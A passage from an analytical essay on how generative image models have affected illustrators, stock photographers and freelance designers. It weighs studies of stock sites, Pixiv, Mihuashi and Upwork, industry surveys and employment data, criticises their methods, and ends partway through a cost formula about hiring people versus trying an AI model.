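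The researchers have since revised their estimates. Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gives these changes relative to the markets that barred AI:

| | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |
| Estimated quality of new images | +10% | +2% |

Buyers bought many more pictures in total, but AI images took sales from human sellers, and purchases of pictures made without AI fell by more than a quarter.

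Every picture on this site costs the same, so AI sellers couldn't undercut anyone. Human sellers lost out because each of their pictures had a smaller chance of selling. When an image does sell, the artist receives only 33% of the net price, or about $1 a month for each image in use if the subscriber pays $30 for ten. In the 2025 data, 73% of images had never sold.

Rough calculations from these estimates suggest that sales per human artist hardly changed, because the number of artists and their total sales fell by almost the same proportion. But each remaining artist made about 20% more images for those sales. The remaining artists probably fared worse than these averages suggest, because those who left seem to have been the weaker ones. Goldberg and Lam trained a program on earlier sales to predict which images were likely to sell, and by this measure the quality of new human-made images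 rose slightly.

The main weakness is the comparison group. Before the policy, 82% of new images under brand names sold, compared with 24% under ordinary terms, so the two markets were very different. An artist who stopped photographing tennis balls could also have switched to coffee cups with a Starbucks logo, which would have added images to the comparison group and exaggerated the estimated fall under ordinary terms. Goldberg and Lam tried other ways of matching the markets, including one designed to limit such spillovers, and got largely similar results.

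The two versions also differ on variety. In the 2025 version, AI images added variety, including kinds of picture that the site had lacked. In the 2026 version, AI images cluster heavily around similar characteristics, which may limit their value to buyers, and human artists respond by moving into niches. The finding that human sales fell is more secure, because both versions report similar losses, about 32% in the first and 28% in the second.

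Specializing in a niche may not protect human creators much. In the 2025 version, AI production grew most under the search terms with the fewest images, and some niche markets switched almost completely to AI. Human-made production fell somewhat less in markets where most pictures show people, by about 17% compared with 23% in the others. The site requires a signed release for any recognisable person, and Goldberg and Lam suspect that human photographers use this to set themselves apart. Buyers who need a picture of a real nurse in a real hospital also have a reason to avoid AI images.

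People have continued to upload AI images to stock sites in large numbers. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) reports about 313 million AI images on Adobe's site and 342 million others. Users had uploaded nearly as many AI images in three years as other works in the previous twenty, and Adobe had reportedly begun to limit submissions. These are counts of images offered for sale, most of which may never sell.

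### Artists who leave before the competition arrives

On the site that Goldberg and Lam studied, the number of new images fell by about 11% in the six months between the announcement that it would accept AI images and the policy's start. AI sellers can't have caused the drop by taking sales, because the site wasn't yet accepting their work. Some artists may have expected a picture to earn less over its lifetime once AI images arrived. Others may have left in protest.

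NYU Stern's *When Adding is Subtracting* (2026) describes a study of two art platforms by Hongxian Huang, Runshan Fu and Anindya Ghose. Creators became less active on one platform after it launched an AI image generator, and more active on the other after it banned AI art. They worried most about being replaced, the low quality of AI work and copyright infringement.

Artists may have moved their work from one platform to the other, in which case the total changed less than either result suggests. Still, the study suggests that when other studies find artists uploading less after a site allows AI images, some of the drop may be a reaction to the site's attitude rather than to lost demand.

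### Lost attention on Pixiv

Data on viewers help distinguish between the two explanations. Pixiv is the world's largest site for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation, and its users bookmark the pictures they like. On 3 October 2022 the American company Anlatan launched NovelAI's image generator, a version of Stable Diffusion that specialised in this style and cost as little as $10 a month. By November, AI images made up about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4% of new comics.

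*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) used comic artists as the comparison group for illustrators. A comic has to show the same character from panel to panel, which the model couldn't do, whereas an illustration usually stands alone. The data cover about 735,000 creators who had posted before the model's launch, and end in March 2023. Relative to comic artists, illustrators uploaded 10.1% fewer pictures.

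Viewers reacted much more strongly than artists did. Each illustration made without AI received around 30% fewer new bookmarks a month, again relative to comics. Illustrators on Pixiv don't earn money directly from bookmarks, but they sell subscriptions and draw on request, and they find their customers among the people who like their work.

Most of the new competition came from illustrators who joined after the launch, who made almost 90% of the AI images. Those who worked mainly with AI each posted about 15 pictures a month, compared with 1.6 for an established illustrator. Fewer than 0.5% of established creators switched to posting mostly AI images. More of them may have used a model for sketches or backgrounds, but the data can't show this.

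Most art on Pixiv depicts characters from existing franchises such as *Pokémon*, and AI users concentrated on some franchises far more than others. For each franchise, Kim and colleagues divided the monthly number of AI illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of all illustrations before it. An increase in this ratio from 0 to 0.5 was associated with a further fall of about 45% in bookmarks per post and about 7% in uploads. Protest alone would not explain why bookmarks fell most where AI images were most common. The link with uploads is much weaker and could be due to chance ($p = 0.075$).

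Some illustrators tried to avoid competing with AI users. Among the 15% whose usual tags were most popular with AI users, the share of such tags fell by about two percentage points from around 20%. Illustrators in the most crowded franchises also began to draw characters from a wider range of franchises. Part of the change in tags may be a return to normal habits, since a group selected for using certain tags unusually often will tend to use them less later. The other illustrators' use of these tags rose slightly, which is consistent with this explanation.

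### Whether comics are a fair comparison

Comic artists are an imperfect comparison group. For about 21% of them, illustrations made up more than 40% of their work. If AI hurt these artists too, the true fall among illustrators was larger than 10.1%. But viewers tired of AI illustrations may have turned to comics, in which case the extra bookmarks for comics would make the illustrators' loss look larger than it was.

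The result for people who earn money from their art depends heavily on this comparison. Kim and colleagues report a fall in uploads of 14.3% for commercial illustrators, meaning those who usually link to a shop or subscription page, and 9.4% for other illustrators. But their estimates also show commercial comic artists posting about 12% more than other comic artists after the launch. Compared directly with other illustrators, commercial illustrators cut their uploads by less. Their reported fall is larger only because they are compared with commercial comic artists, who were posting more. Commercial illustrators may have missed out on growth they would otherwise have had, or something unrelated to AI, such as a busy season for selling comics, may have made that comparison group unusual.

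The technical barrier that protected comic artists is also lower now that image models are better at keeping a character consistent, although they may still be unable to make a long comic. Consistent faces alone wouldn't replace a comic artist, who also has to write the story and pace it across the page. But a researcher who repeated the Pixiv study today could no longer assume that image models have little effect on comics.

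### More commissions at lower prices

Three days after NovelAI's launch, hackers stole its image model and released it, so anyone with a suitable computer could run it for free. The leak reached China, where few people had been able to use foreign image generators. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) studied how the leak affected Mihuashi, a Chinese website where clients post a description and a budget and choose among the artists who apply. The researchers collected 197,068 orders from January 2022 to February 2023 and compared orders for full-body drawings of anime characters, which the model drew well, with orders for wallpapers, which they expected it to draw badly.

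Zhang and colleagues report that prices fell by 64%, orders rose by 121% and revenue rose by 56%. These percentages can't all be right. Revenue is price multiplied by the number of orders, and $0.36 \times 2.21$ is about 0.80, which would be a fall of 20%. The mistake is in the conversion. The regressions measured changes in logarithms, and a coefficient $\beta$ corresponds to a percentage change of

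$$100\,(e^{\beta}-1)$$

The price coefficient of −0.643 therefore means a fall of 47%, and the other figures change as well:

| Relative to wallpapers | Average price | Orders | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All character drawings | −47% | +235% | +76% |
| For personal use | −63% | 19 times as many | 7 times as much |
| For commercial use | −9% | +48% | +34% |

The corrected figures make the growth look even larger. Taken at face value, they imply a price elasticity of about 1.9, comfortably above 1.

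However, the average price can fall without any particular drawing getting cheaper. If thousands of fans start ordering cheap drawings, they pull down the average even if game companies pay the same as before. Personal orders must have been rare before the leak, because the nineteenfold rise amounts to only about 130 extra orders a week. Zhang and colleagues also measured price by the lowest figure in the client's stated budget, and clients completed only about a third of the orders they posted. The pattern is similar for completed orders, where prices fell by 39% and revenue rose by 97%.

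The comparison is also weak because it has only one affected and one unaffected category. Anything else that happened to character drawings that autumn, such as a promotion aimed at fans, would look like an effect of the leak. Zhang and colleagues describe commercial orders as relatively stable, yet the estimate shows them rising by 48% relative to wallpapers. Wallpaper orders probably fell, which would account for part of the measured growth in character drawings. The near-zero standard errors are an artefact of having only two categories and do not mean that the estimates are precise.

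Artists who had registered before the leak received 97% of the orders completed after it, so newcomers with a free model did not take over the market. Nobody recorded how many of the established artists used the model. An artist who drew three times as many characters at half the price each would have earned 50% more, but whether they were better off depends on how long each drawing took.

### How uploads can fall while orders rise

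The studies of Pixiv and Mihuashi cover the same model over the same months, but their results seem to conflict. One reason both can be true is that the two sites' users want different things. Visitors to Pixiv browse free pictures, and many are happy with any attractive drawing of a favourite character, so an AI image can replace a human one. A client on Mihuashi often wants a drawing of their own character, with the right scar and coat, and needs somebody to keep correcting it until it matches. There the model could reduce the artist's work without removing the client's reason to hire one.

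AI images on Pixiv also competed for viewers' limited time. On Mihuashi, lower prices could bring in new clients.

The two studies also measured different things. An artist busy with commissions may post less on Pixiv and earn more, and neither group of researchers could track individuals across sites. Even on Pixiv, the less active half of illustrators, who had posted no more than about once a month, increased their uploads by about 7%. Kim and colleagues speculate that AI may have helped these artists with sketches or details.

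The good news for artists from Mihuashi is probably more out of date than the bad news from Pixiv. Zhang and colleagues thought clients still needed artists because image models couldn't make slight changes on request. Chat assistants can now make such changes, and fans who paid for cheap drawings are probably easier for artists to lose than game companies are.

### Freelance design work

Upwork, a large American website for freelancers, covers a wider range of design work than either art site. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, compared Upwork freelancers who sold design, image and art services with freelancers in occupations that image models affected less. OpenAI released DALL·E 2 in April 2022, and Midjourney opened to the public in July. Up to April 2023, image freelancers got 2.1% fewer jobs a month and earned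 5.2% less than they otherwise would have. Earnings fell by more than the number of jobs, so the average job paid about 3% less.

The typical freelancer in the data earned around $200 a month on the site, so a 5.2% loss is only about $10. But the data cover only profiles that were still active and searchable in April 2023. Illustrators who had already closed their accounts are missing, which probably makes the losses look smaller than they were. The data also leave out work that freelancers found elsewhere.

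Other researchers counted the jobs that clients advertised, and their results disagree more sharply. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, cite a study by Demirci and colleagues that found a 17% fall in postings for image creation, compared with 21% for writing and coding. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report double-digit falls in postings for graphic design and 3D modelling after image models arrived. But Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, looked for an effect on image-related jobs at another large freelance site and found none distinguishable from chance.

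| Study | What it measured | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | Jobs per image freelancer | −2.1% |
| Demirci and colleagues | Postings for image creation | −17% |
| Liu and colleagues, July to November 2022 | Postings for image-related work | −0.2% (−8% to +8%) |
| Liu and colleagues, after ChatGPT | Postings for image-related work | −5% (−11% to +1%) |

The ranges in brackets, calculated from the published standard errors, show how much chance could have affected each result. Both ranges easily include a fall of 2%, so Liu and colleagues' result doesn't contradict that of Hui and colleagues, but neither range includes a fall of 17%. Differences in the sites, job categories and comparison groups could all contribute to the gap. A narrow category such as logos or 3D models may also have lost work while image-related jobs as a whole did not.

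Liu and colleagues concluded that the image models of the time might not be powerful or versatile enough to affect many freelance jobs. That was reasonable for data ending in August 2023, but it can't be used to predict what clients do with a model that can add lettering to a poster and revise it on request. The estimate for the period after ChatGPT's release is already more negative than the estimate for the period before, although the difference could be due to chance.

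Freelancers use the models too, so a job that stays on the site may involve much less work than before. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh who find clients through online platforms. Ten of the 11 who worked in design and media used AI, and seven of the 11 said it was replacing work. Mostafizur Rahman, a graphic designer and video editor, said that a logo that used to take three to five days now takes AI 15 minutes at most. Eleven people can't represent a whole trade, but Rahman's example shows why a freelancer might both welcome and fear AI. He can finish far more logos with it, but he also has to compete with other designers who can do the same.

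### Whether the best workers are protected

Skilled designers had a way to avoid competing with an earlier kind of AI. Lysyakov and Viswanathan's *Threatened by AI* studied a website where clients hold logo design contests with a cash prize for the winner. The site then began to offer an AI logo maker, which Maryland Smith's *Design AI Poses a Threat to Human Designers' Jobs* (2022) describes as an alternative to holding a contest. The tool made simple logos and was not a text-to-image model. It took over some of the cheaper work, and some designers who had mostly entered contests for simple logos left the site.

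More capable designers moved to contests for complex designs. Those with a record of winning also submitted more entries to each contest and made them more complex and emotionally expressive. Unsuccessful designers entered a wider range of contests without changing the quality of their work. This evidence suggests that ability protects people, at least when machines can do only the easy jobs.

On Upwork, ability didn't seem to protect freelancers. Hui and colleagues measured it in several ways, including past earnings, past performance, hourly rate and the skill level required in earlier jobs. Freelancers who ranked higher on these measures didn't lose less, and there were signs that the best lost more than others. In INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*, Hui describes high-quality freelancers as "losing out more than anyone else". Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*,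 the researchers' own summary, also reports especially large losses among experienced freelancers with higher prices. The original paper calls the evidence only suggestive. Its main analysis also concerned writers after the release of ChatGPT, so the finding may not apply equally to illustrators.

The Pixiv study is weaker evidence on this question than it first appears. The most productive 1% of illustrators cut their uploads by about 15%, more than any other group, while those in the middle cut theirs by 7 to 10%. Earlier studies of prominent photographers and digital artists had found falls of 21% to 38%. But the Pixiv study measures productivity by the number of pictures posted, and someone who posts 12 a month isn't necessarily better than someone who posts one. Prolific artists may have had more to gain from attention, and so more reason to cut back when it fell.

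The findings conflict partly because the studies examined different tools. A logo maker that produces only simple designs can't compete in complex contests, whereas DALL·E 2 and Midjourney could produce elaborate pictures from the start. The outcomes also differed, since Lysyakov and Viswanathan measured which contests capable designers entered and Hui and colleagues measured how much freelancers earned. If good designers leave the simple contests for the complex ones, each complex contest has more entrants, and the designers who were already there win less often, even if the AI never competes with them.

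More recent data suggest that clients are paying less attention to ability. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, analysed 2.26 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They trained a program to predict how many contracts a freelancer would win from their hourly rate and their profile, which includes education, experience and reviews. They then measured how much the rate and the profile each contributed to the prediction. After ChatGPT's release, the profile's contribution fell by about 7.8% in the most exposed occupations relative to unexposed ones, and the rate's contribution rose by 1.1%. Freelancers with strong profiles lost part of their advantage, and work shifted towards freelancers who charged less.

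These effects are modest, but they were largest at the end of the period, when the models were best. Siddiq and Zhang covered every kind of work on the site and measured exposure to language models, so they may have missed much of the effect of image models on illustrators. They used profiles and hourly rates from March 2026 in place of the ones clients had seen in earlier years. The data leave out freelancers who had closed their accounts by then.

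The best workers can therefore be the most likely to stay in business and still lose much of their advantage. Weaker human sellers seem to have left the stock site first, while strong workers on Upwork stayed but had less of an advantage over cheaper rivals. Buyers with demanding commercial work may be an exception, since on Mihuashi they offered only about 9% less after the leak. Keeping those clients may be enough for an established illustrator, but the years it takes to become that good may now bring a smaller reward, which matters more to a beginner.

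## Which creative roles are exposed

A beginner choosing a specialism needs to know what models can do in each role, and whether clients will still pay a person for the rest. Exposure is the share of a role's paid tasks that a model can do well enough for the buyer. Replacement means the buyer stops paying a person. High exposure doesn't always lead to replacement. For example, a model that halves the time each picture takes can leave illustrators with more work if lower prices bring in enough new orders.

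A role's exposure also depends on the tasks the model can't do. Suppose a model can do 80% of the work in two roles. In the first, a magazine's picture editor can do the rest in a spare hour, so the magazine stops hiring an illustrator. In the second, the rest is a week of meetings with set builders, so someone is still needed in the role.

Pay can also fall before a model does any of the work. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* quotes Israt Jahan, a Bangladeshi marketing freelancer whose clients sometimes offer less for a design by saying, "I can do this with AI, too," without having to prove it.

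### Four features of a role

Small failure rates add up when a job needs many connected pictures. Suppose a model gets a recurring character right 95% of the time. In a book of 32 pictures, the character would be right in every picture only 19% of the time, since $0.95^{32} \approx 0.19$. The average book would need only one or two repairs, but someone would have to compare every page with the others to find the errors.

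How much error people tolerate in a picture depends on its use. A reader of a recipe blog won't mind a spoon with an odd handle, but a surgeon will mind a misplaced artery. A strict standard protects a role only if errors are hard to spot, however. *Creative Disruption* (2026), a report by the Californian art school Otis College, found that in film post-production, AI is most reliable at tasks with a clear right answer, such as removing a safety wire from a shot.

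The need for exclusive rights gives some buyers, such as the owner of a mascot, a reason to pay for human drawing.

Illustrators who work closely with a client help decide what the picture is for. An illustrator who only receives a written brief is easy to replace with a model that can be given the same brief. In Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration*, the art director Amber Day says clients now care more about message and voice than about drawing style, which has become easy to copy.

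Applied to eight roles, the four features give roughly this picture, though individual jobs vary a good deal:

| Role | Pictures | Tolerance for error | Need for exclusive rights | Closeness to client | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock illustrator | Single | High | Low | None | Very high |
| Editorial illustrator | Mostly single | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Book illustrator | Single covers, connected pages | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
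| Concept artist | Loosely connected | High for drafts | Low for drafts | High | High |
| Comic artist | Closely connected | Medium | High | Varies | Medium and rising |
| Photographer | Both | Low for real people and events | Varies | High on a shoot | Mixed |
| Production designer | Connected | Low | Medium | High | Fairly low |
| Art director | Connected across a campaign | Low | High | Very high | Medium |

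Stock illustrators have none of the four protections. On the site that Goldberg and Lam studied, sales of human-made images fell by more than a quarter. Editorial illustrators, who draw for newspapers and magazines, are in a similar position, but they respond to a particular article and often know the art editor. Nobody seems to have measured their losses separately. One illustrator told Creative Boom that budgets had shrunk and publications had closed, which would have hurt her even without AI.

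Book illustrators benefit when publishers are cautious about AI, but not all publishers are. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 artists, one of whom said that clients in publishing strongly enforce rules against AI while clients in advertising are less strict. SmarterArticles' *Who Draws the Next Gruffalo* (2026) describes Ain Moses, a 25-year-old Malaysian who took a job as an illustrator at a publisher and, in her words, "ended up becoming a prompt editor". She described this on Instagram and got about seven million views, far more than most people in her position could expect. She also got several commissions to draw, and resigned.

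Concept artists draw possible versions of a character or place before a film or game studio settles on one. They are exposed even though they work on ideas, which should be safe under the popular formula of human vision and machine execution. Most of their drawings never leave the studio, so mistakes do little harm and nobody needs to own the copyright. An art director quoted in Adobe's *The Future of Creative Work* (2026) works under a rule that allows AI for storyboards and mock-ups but forbids generated people in final advertisements. A rule like this protects whoever makes the final picture, but not the concept artist.

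An art director at a Californian games company told Otis College that the company didn't use AI at all, partly because fans disliked it and partly because it wasn't efficient enough at 2D art. The fans' dislike will probably last longer than the inefficiency.

Comic artists are losing the protection they had when models couldn't keep a character consistent. Corrêa de Brito (2026) reports in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* that comic artists told Britain's Association of Illustrators that they had lost work to AI and that clients had hired them to redraw or refine AI-generated pictures.

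Photographers' exposure depends on whether the buyer needs a record of something real. A couple can't replace their wedding photographer with an image model, but a bank that wants a picture of a happy couple can generate one. AI also does some of the editing on real shoots. In Adobe's survey, 57.6% of American photography professionals used it substantially to remove distractions from backgrounds, while only 8.1% used it substantially when setting up cameras and lights.

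A production designer is responsible for the look of a film, including its sets, locations and props. A model can draw a convincing throne room, but a crew has to build the room within a budget, on a particular stage, and with space for the camera. I know of no figures for production designers alone. How much work they get depends mostly on how many films studios make.

Art directors spend much of their time working with other people, and AI is used less for that work. Fewer than a quarter of the American creative professionals in Adobe's survey used AI in reviews with collaborators. The theory of expertise predicted fewer but better-paid art directors, because the model takes over their mock-ups first. Art directors are still at risk. One artist in Jiang and colleagues' survey, who had worked as an art director, concept artist and 3D artist, reported being fired.

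### What artists report losing

The Association of Illustrators surveyed 549 illustrators in 2026. *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), an article in the Beijing newspaper 新京报, reports that 46% had lost work because a client chose generative AI, up from 32% in 2025. More than half had earned less from illustration over the previous 12 months. The Bookseller reports that a quarter of the illustrators in an earlier Society of Authors survey had lost work.

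| Survey | Who answered | Lost work | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association of Illustrators, 2026 | 549 illustrators | 46% had lost work to AI | Down for more than half |
| Association of Photographers, January 2026 | About 600 of 3,000 members | 58% had lost work to AI | Up 10% on the year |
| Jiang and colleagues, October 2025 to January 2026 | 378 verified visual artists | 90% said AI had reduced their opportunities | 54% said AI had reduced it |

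The share of illustrators who said they had ever lost work to AI rose from 32% to 46%. This doesn't mean that the rate of loss is rising, because the share can't fall among the same people, and the respondents also changed from year to year.

People who have lost work have more reason to answer. In its call for responses, the Association of Illustrators' *AI and the Future of Illustration* invited people whom AI had not affected, but it also said that the data would support campaigning and talks with government. If affected illustrators are $k$ times as likely to respond as unaffected ones, and a share $o$ of respondents report a loss, the true share is

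$$p = \frac{o}{o + k(1-o)}$$

When 46% of the illustrators who answer a survey report losing work to image models, the true share is 30% if affected illustrators are twice as likely as others to respond, and 22% if they are three times as likely. Nobody knows the actual ratio of response rates. Losses can also go unreported, because clients who use a model instead of an illustrator seldom tell the illustrator.

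Among illustrators who considered themselves part of a marginalised group, 60% had lost work, compared with 36% of the others. Since 46% of all respondents had lost work, about 42% of respondents must have placed themselves in a marginalised group. The gap in lost work might reflect discrimination, but the groups may also differ in age, experience or kind of work.

Illustrators' losses vary widely. SmarterArticles puts the average loss among affected illustrators in the 2025 survey at £9,262. In 2026, just over half of those who could estimate their loss put it at £2,500 or more for the year, and nearly a quarter put it at £10,000 or more. A few large losses can raise an average well above what the typical illustrator loses. The association warned against blaming AI for everything, because the economy is weak and clients have been cutting creative budgets for years.

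According to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI*, members of Britain's Association of Photographers licensed 65% fewer commissioned images, yet their income rose by 10%. They may have charged more for the jobs they kept or earned money in other ways, and photographers who had given up were probably no longer members. Only a fifth of members answered the survey, so the 58% who lost work would be about 12% of the membership if no one else had.

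The average loss per photographer is the most alarming figure from that survey, but also the weakest. PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI* reports that it more than doubled in a year, and PetaPixel gives it as £34,900. PetaPixel also gives a total of £1,012 million, but converts this to $1.4 million, so the total must be £1.012 million. Dividing that by £34,900 gives 29, so the average seems to come from just 29 photographers, and one or two very large claims could have changed it substantially.

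Jiang and colleagues checked that their respondents were real artists. They recruited 35 through a convention and trusted contacts, and 343 through online communities, where applicants had to show a portfolio or similar evidence. This prevents fraud but doesn't make the sample typical, because recruitment relied heavily on the first author's social network and, as the researchers acknowledge, a survey about AI's effects on the workplace attracts people with strong complaints. Of the respondents, 99% disliked generative AI and 85% never used it in their work.

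By contrast, Adobe, which sells AI tools to designers, found that 85.6% of the American creative professionals it surveyed were positive about AI overall, though 46.2% also thought it was likely to threaten their profession. More than half of the creatives in the Envato survey that May described used AI every day. These surveys probably sampled different populations. They show that many artists have lost work, but not what share of the profession has.

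### When the client brings the picture

In the illustrators' survey, 62% of the 549 respondents had received AI images in a client's brief or mood board (a collection of pictures that conveys a style), and clients had asked 36% to copy, alter or redraw an AI image. Such requests reverse the popular formula of human vision and machine execution, because the machine supplies the picture and the illustrator does the execution.

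A generated mood board may be harmless, since it can convey a mood as well as the magazine cuttings clients used to bring. But when a client wants the picture copied, the artist no longer chooses the layout, light and viewpoint. The client may not have chosen them either, because a client who typed one line and liked the result has only approved the model's composition. Ghirlandaio also had to follow an agreed drawing, but he had worked out the figures in it.

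Some artists now have to work from AI output that their clients send. A 3D artist told Jiang and colleagues about having to "springboard off" clients' AI images. In the same survey, 45% of respondents said they came across AI images in their work every day. Lamia Siddiqua, a graphic designer in Bangladesh, said many clients now get an idea from AI and send it as the brief, which she then has to redo.

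Clients who already have a generated picture may still pay an illustrator to redraw it. Some probably need a corrected hand, a larger file or more pictures that match. Others work under rules like the one Adobe's art director described, which allow AI in planning but not in the final work. Some may want copyright, but under the U.S. Copyright Office's approach, an illustrator who traces a generated composition could probably claim only what she adds to it.

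The arrangement also makes it easy for clients to underpay. In the earlier example, an illustrator charged $500 for two hours of vision and eight of execution. Suppose a client arrives with a generated picture and offers $250, because the hard part seems to be done. Redrawing it still takes eight hours, so the illustrator earns about $31 an hour instead of $50. Of the illustrators surveyed, 31% had faced pressure to lower their fees and 27% shorter deadlines. Not all of that pressure came with redrawing jobs, and 65% of the artists in Jiang and colleagues' survey had seen no change in how quickly clients expected work.

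Illustrators who were asked to do redrawing may not do it regularly. The survey doesn't show how many refused or how much of illustrators' paid work consists of redrawing. But an illustrator who does a lot of it loses the part of the job that was supposed to become more valuable.

### What the employment statistics can show

Official statistics avoid the bias that arises when angry people are more likely to answer a survey, but they rarely show why a job disappeared. Makridis (2025), in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, compared American artistic occupations from 2017 to 2024, using an index of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or help with. If AI were hurting artists' pay, earnings in the most exposed occupations should have fallen behind after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but they did not. In some versions of the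 analysis, these occupations did have weaker employment growth in 2023.

Makridis, in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, gives the scores for some occupations:

| Occupation | Exposure to language models |
|---|---|
| Music directors and composers | About 0.70 |
| Special effects artists and animators | About 0.54 |
| Art directors | About 0.50 |
| Craft artists | About 0.27 |
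| Actors | About 0.18 |
| Dancers | About 0.04 |

A language model can help an art director write a brief, but the index doesn't measure how well an image model can paint a harbour. If image models cut illustrators' pay but the index doesn't rank illustrators as especially exposed, the comparison won't show that AI caused the loss. It also can't detect a loss that affects all artists equally. The data end in 2024, before chat assistants could make and revise pictures as they do now.

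Makridis used a household survey that includes freelancers, whom the employer data leave out. The more exposed artists in the survey earned slightly more in 2023, but that advantage partly faded in 2024. Their hours rose and stayed up, so they may have been earning less per hour by 2024. People who had left art altogether would no longer have been counted as artists.

In *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, the economics writer Joseph Politano (2026) counts more than 200,000 American jobs lost in creative industries over four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year. Nearly half were in film and sound recording, and more than 70,000 were in publishing. The remaining 30,000 or so were in all other creative industries, including graphic design and broadcasting.

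Politano's best evidence that AI played a part is that every digital sector he examined is losing jobs while in-person entertainment is growing. This is suggestive, but social media could produce the same pattern by drawing audiences away from films and magazines. He accepts that the causes are hard to separate. Axios (2026) attributes the losses in film and music largely to the end of the streaming boom, mergers and production moving abroad.

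Makridis and Politano can both be right because they measured different things. Makridis tracked artists' earnings in any industry, while Politano counted jobs of every kind in creative industries. When a film studio closes, Politano's count includes the accountants and electricians who lose their jobs along with the artists. Average earnings can also hold steady while jobs disappear, if the people who remain earn as much as before. A quarter of the job losses Politano counted came in the last year, well after Makridis's data end.

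Otis College states more firmly that AI isn't responsible for California's loss of about 114,000 creative jobs since late 2022. It divided the change into national, industry-wide and Californian effects. It attributed half of the loss to California, where costs are high, and the other half to industry-wide effects. But if film companies nationwide used AI to cut staff, those cuts would appear as an industry-wide effect, so the calculation can't rule AI out.

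The report also found that the quarter of California's creative jobs most exposed to AI, which includes artists, writers and software developers, grew faster than the rest. This is stronger evidence, and it counts against mass replacement up to 2025. It is weaker evidence about illustrators, because growth in a larger group such as software developers could easily hide a decline in illustrators' jobs.

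Adobe reports that American job advertisements for creative professionals rose by 8% between September 2025 and April 2026, from about 10,500 to 11,300. The share listing AI skills rose from 10% to 15%. By these figures, advertisements that didn't list AI skills rose by less than 2%, and those that did accounted for about four fifths of the growth. But Adobe switched data sources between the two dates, after the job site Indeed changed its policy, so the rise may not be real. Job advertisements also don't measure how many people were hired, and they rarely include freelance commissions.

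This evidence does not show a general collapse, but averages may hide a widening gap among illustrators. In a survey described by The Daily Cartoonist (2025), median earnings rose for full-time illustrators in the United States and Britain but fell for part-timers, and more illustrators were taking jobs outside the field.

### How beginners learn

Freelancers report the steepest price cuts in the simplest work, which part-timers and beginners often do. Sajjad Hossain, a Bangladeshi student who used to design logos, remembered an unwritten rule in his community against making one for less than five dollars. He said designers now charge one to three dollars, and he blamed inexperienced rivals and template websites as well as AI. Faisal Chowdhury, a freelance web developer, said junior positions had disappeared and one senior graphic designer could do the work of four people, though he may know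 less about designers' jobs than about his own.

Richard Florida, the urbanist who popularised the term "creative class", thinks AI threatens "grind-out jobs" rather than creative people in general (Gioino, 2026, *Creative class guru Richard Florida confronts 189k job wipeout*). But many creative people learned their trade in such jobs, as D&AD (2026) also argues.

In *From Producing to Validating*, Rajpal (2026) argues that freelancers are especially vulnerable because they learn mainly through paid work. A client who used to order an original piece now makes a draft with AI and pays a freelancer less to correct it. The freelancer then removes errors instead of practising the craft. Translators went through this earlier, when agencies began paying them less to correct machine translations. Correcting these could take more care than translating from scratch, because a fluent sentence can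 hide a serious mistake.

Rajpal's paper is an argument supported by cases from translation and software and by interviews that aren't yet published. Drawing differs from those fields in that a junior who redraws generated pictures still practises anatomy, light and line, though not composition. A junior who writes prompts and touches up the results gets much less practice. Juniors can also learn from correcting pictures if an experienced person explains why a picture is wrong, but a freelancer working alone has nobody to do this.

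It is unclear whether people can develop senior judgement without years of making pictures. Some film directors and picture editors have a good eye but can't draw. In Eisenmann and colleagues' experiment, artists wrote better prompts, which suggests that practice in art teaches something that practice with the tool does not, but the experiment can't show which part of the artists' long careers mattered.

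There is some evidence that graduates in general are struggling. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, and their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they took jobs in lower-paying sectors. The paper covers all college subjects, so it can't show how art graduates fared.

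Meanwhile, more people want to enter creative work. Adobe estimates that 12 million American adults are training for it, about three times the number of current creative professionals and students taking creative subjects. More than half have no formal creative education, and 77% consider AI very or extremely important to their plans. Many will probably never sell a picture, but even a small share of them would add a lot of competition for the remaining junior jobs.

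If it takes ten years to train an art director, companies that stop hiring juniors in 2026 won't notice a shortage until about 2036. By then they may not need as many art directors.

### When a model can finish the whole job

The exposure scores above treat a job as a list of tasks. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests whole jobs by giving AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. People judge whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%.

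A rise from one project in 40 to two in five in 13 months is extremely fast. The projects cover many kinds of remote work, including games, architecture and video, so the score for illustration alone could be higher or lower. The agents also start with a finished brief. A client who asks for a boat may really want a cover that looks nothing like last year's, and the agents don't have to find that out.

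A model can take a lot of work even if it fails more often than it succeeds, because a client can try it first and hire a person only when it fails. Let $H$ be the price of hiring a person, $t$ the cost of trying the model and checking the result, and $p$ the chance that the result is good enough. The client's expected cost is

$$t + (1-p)H$$

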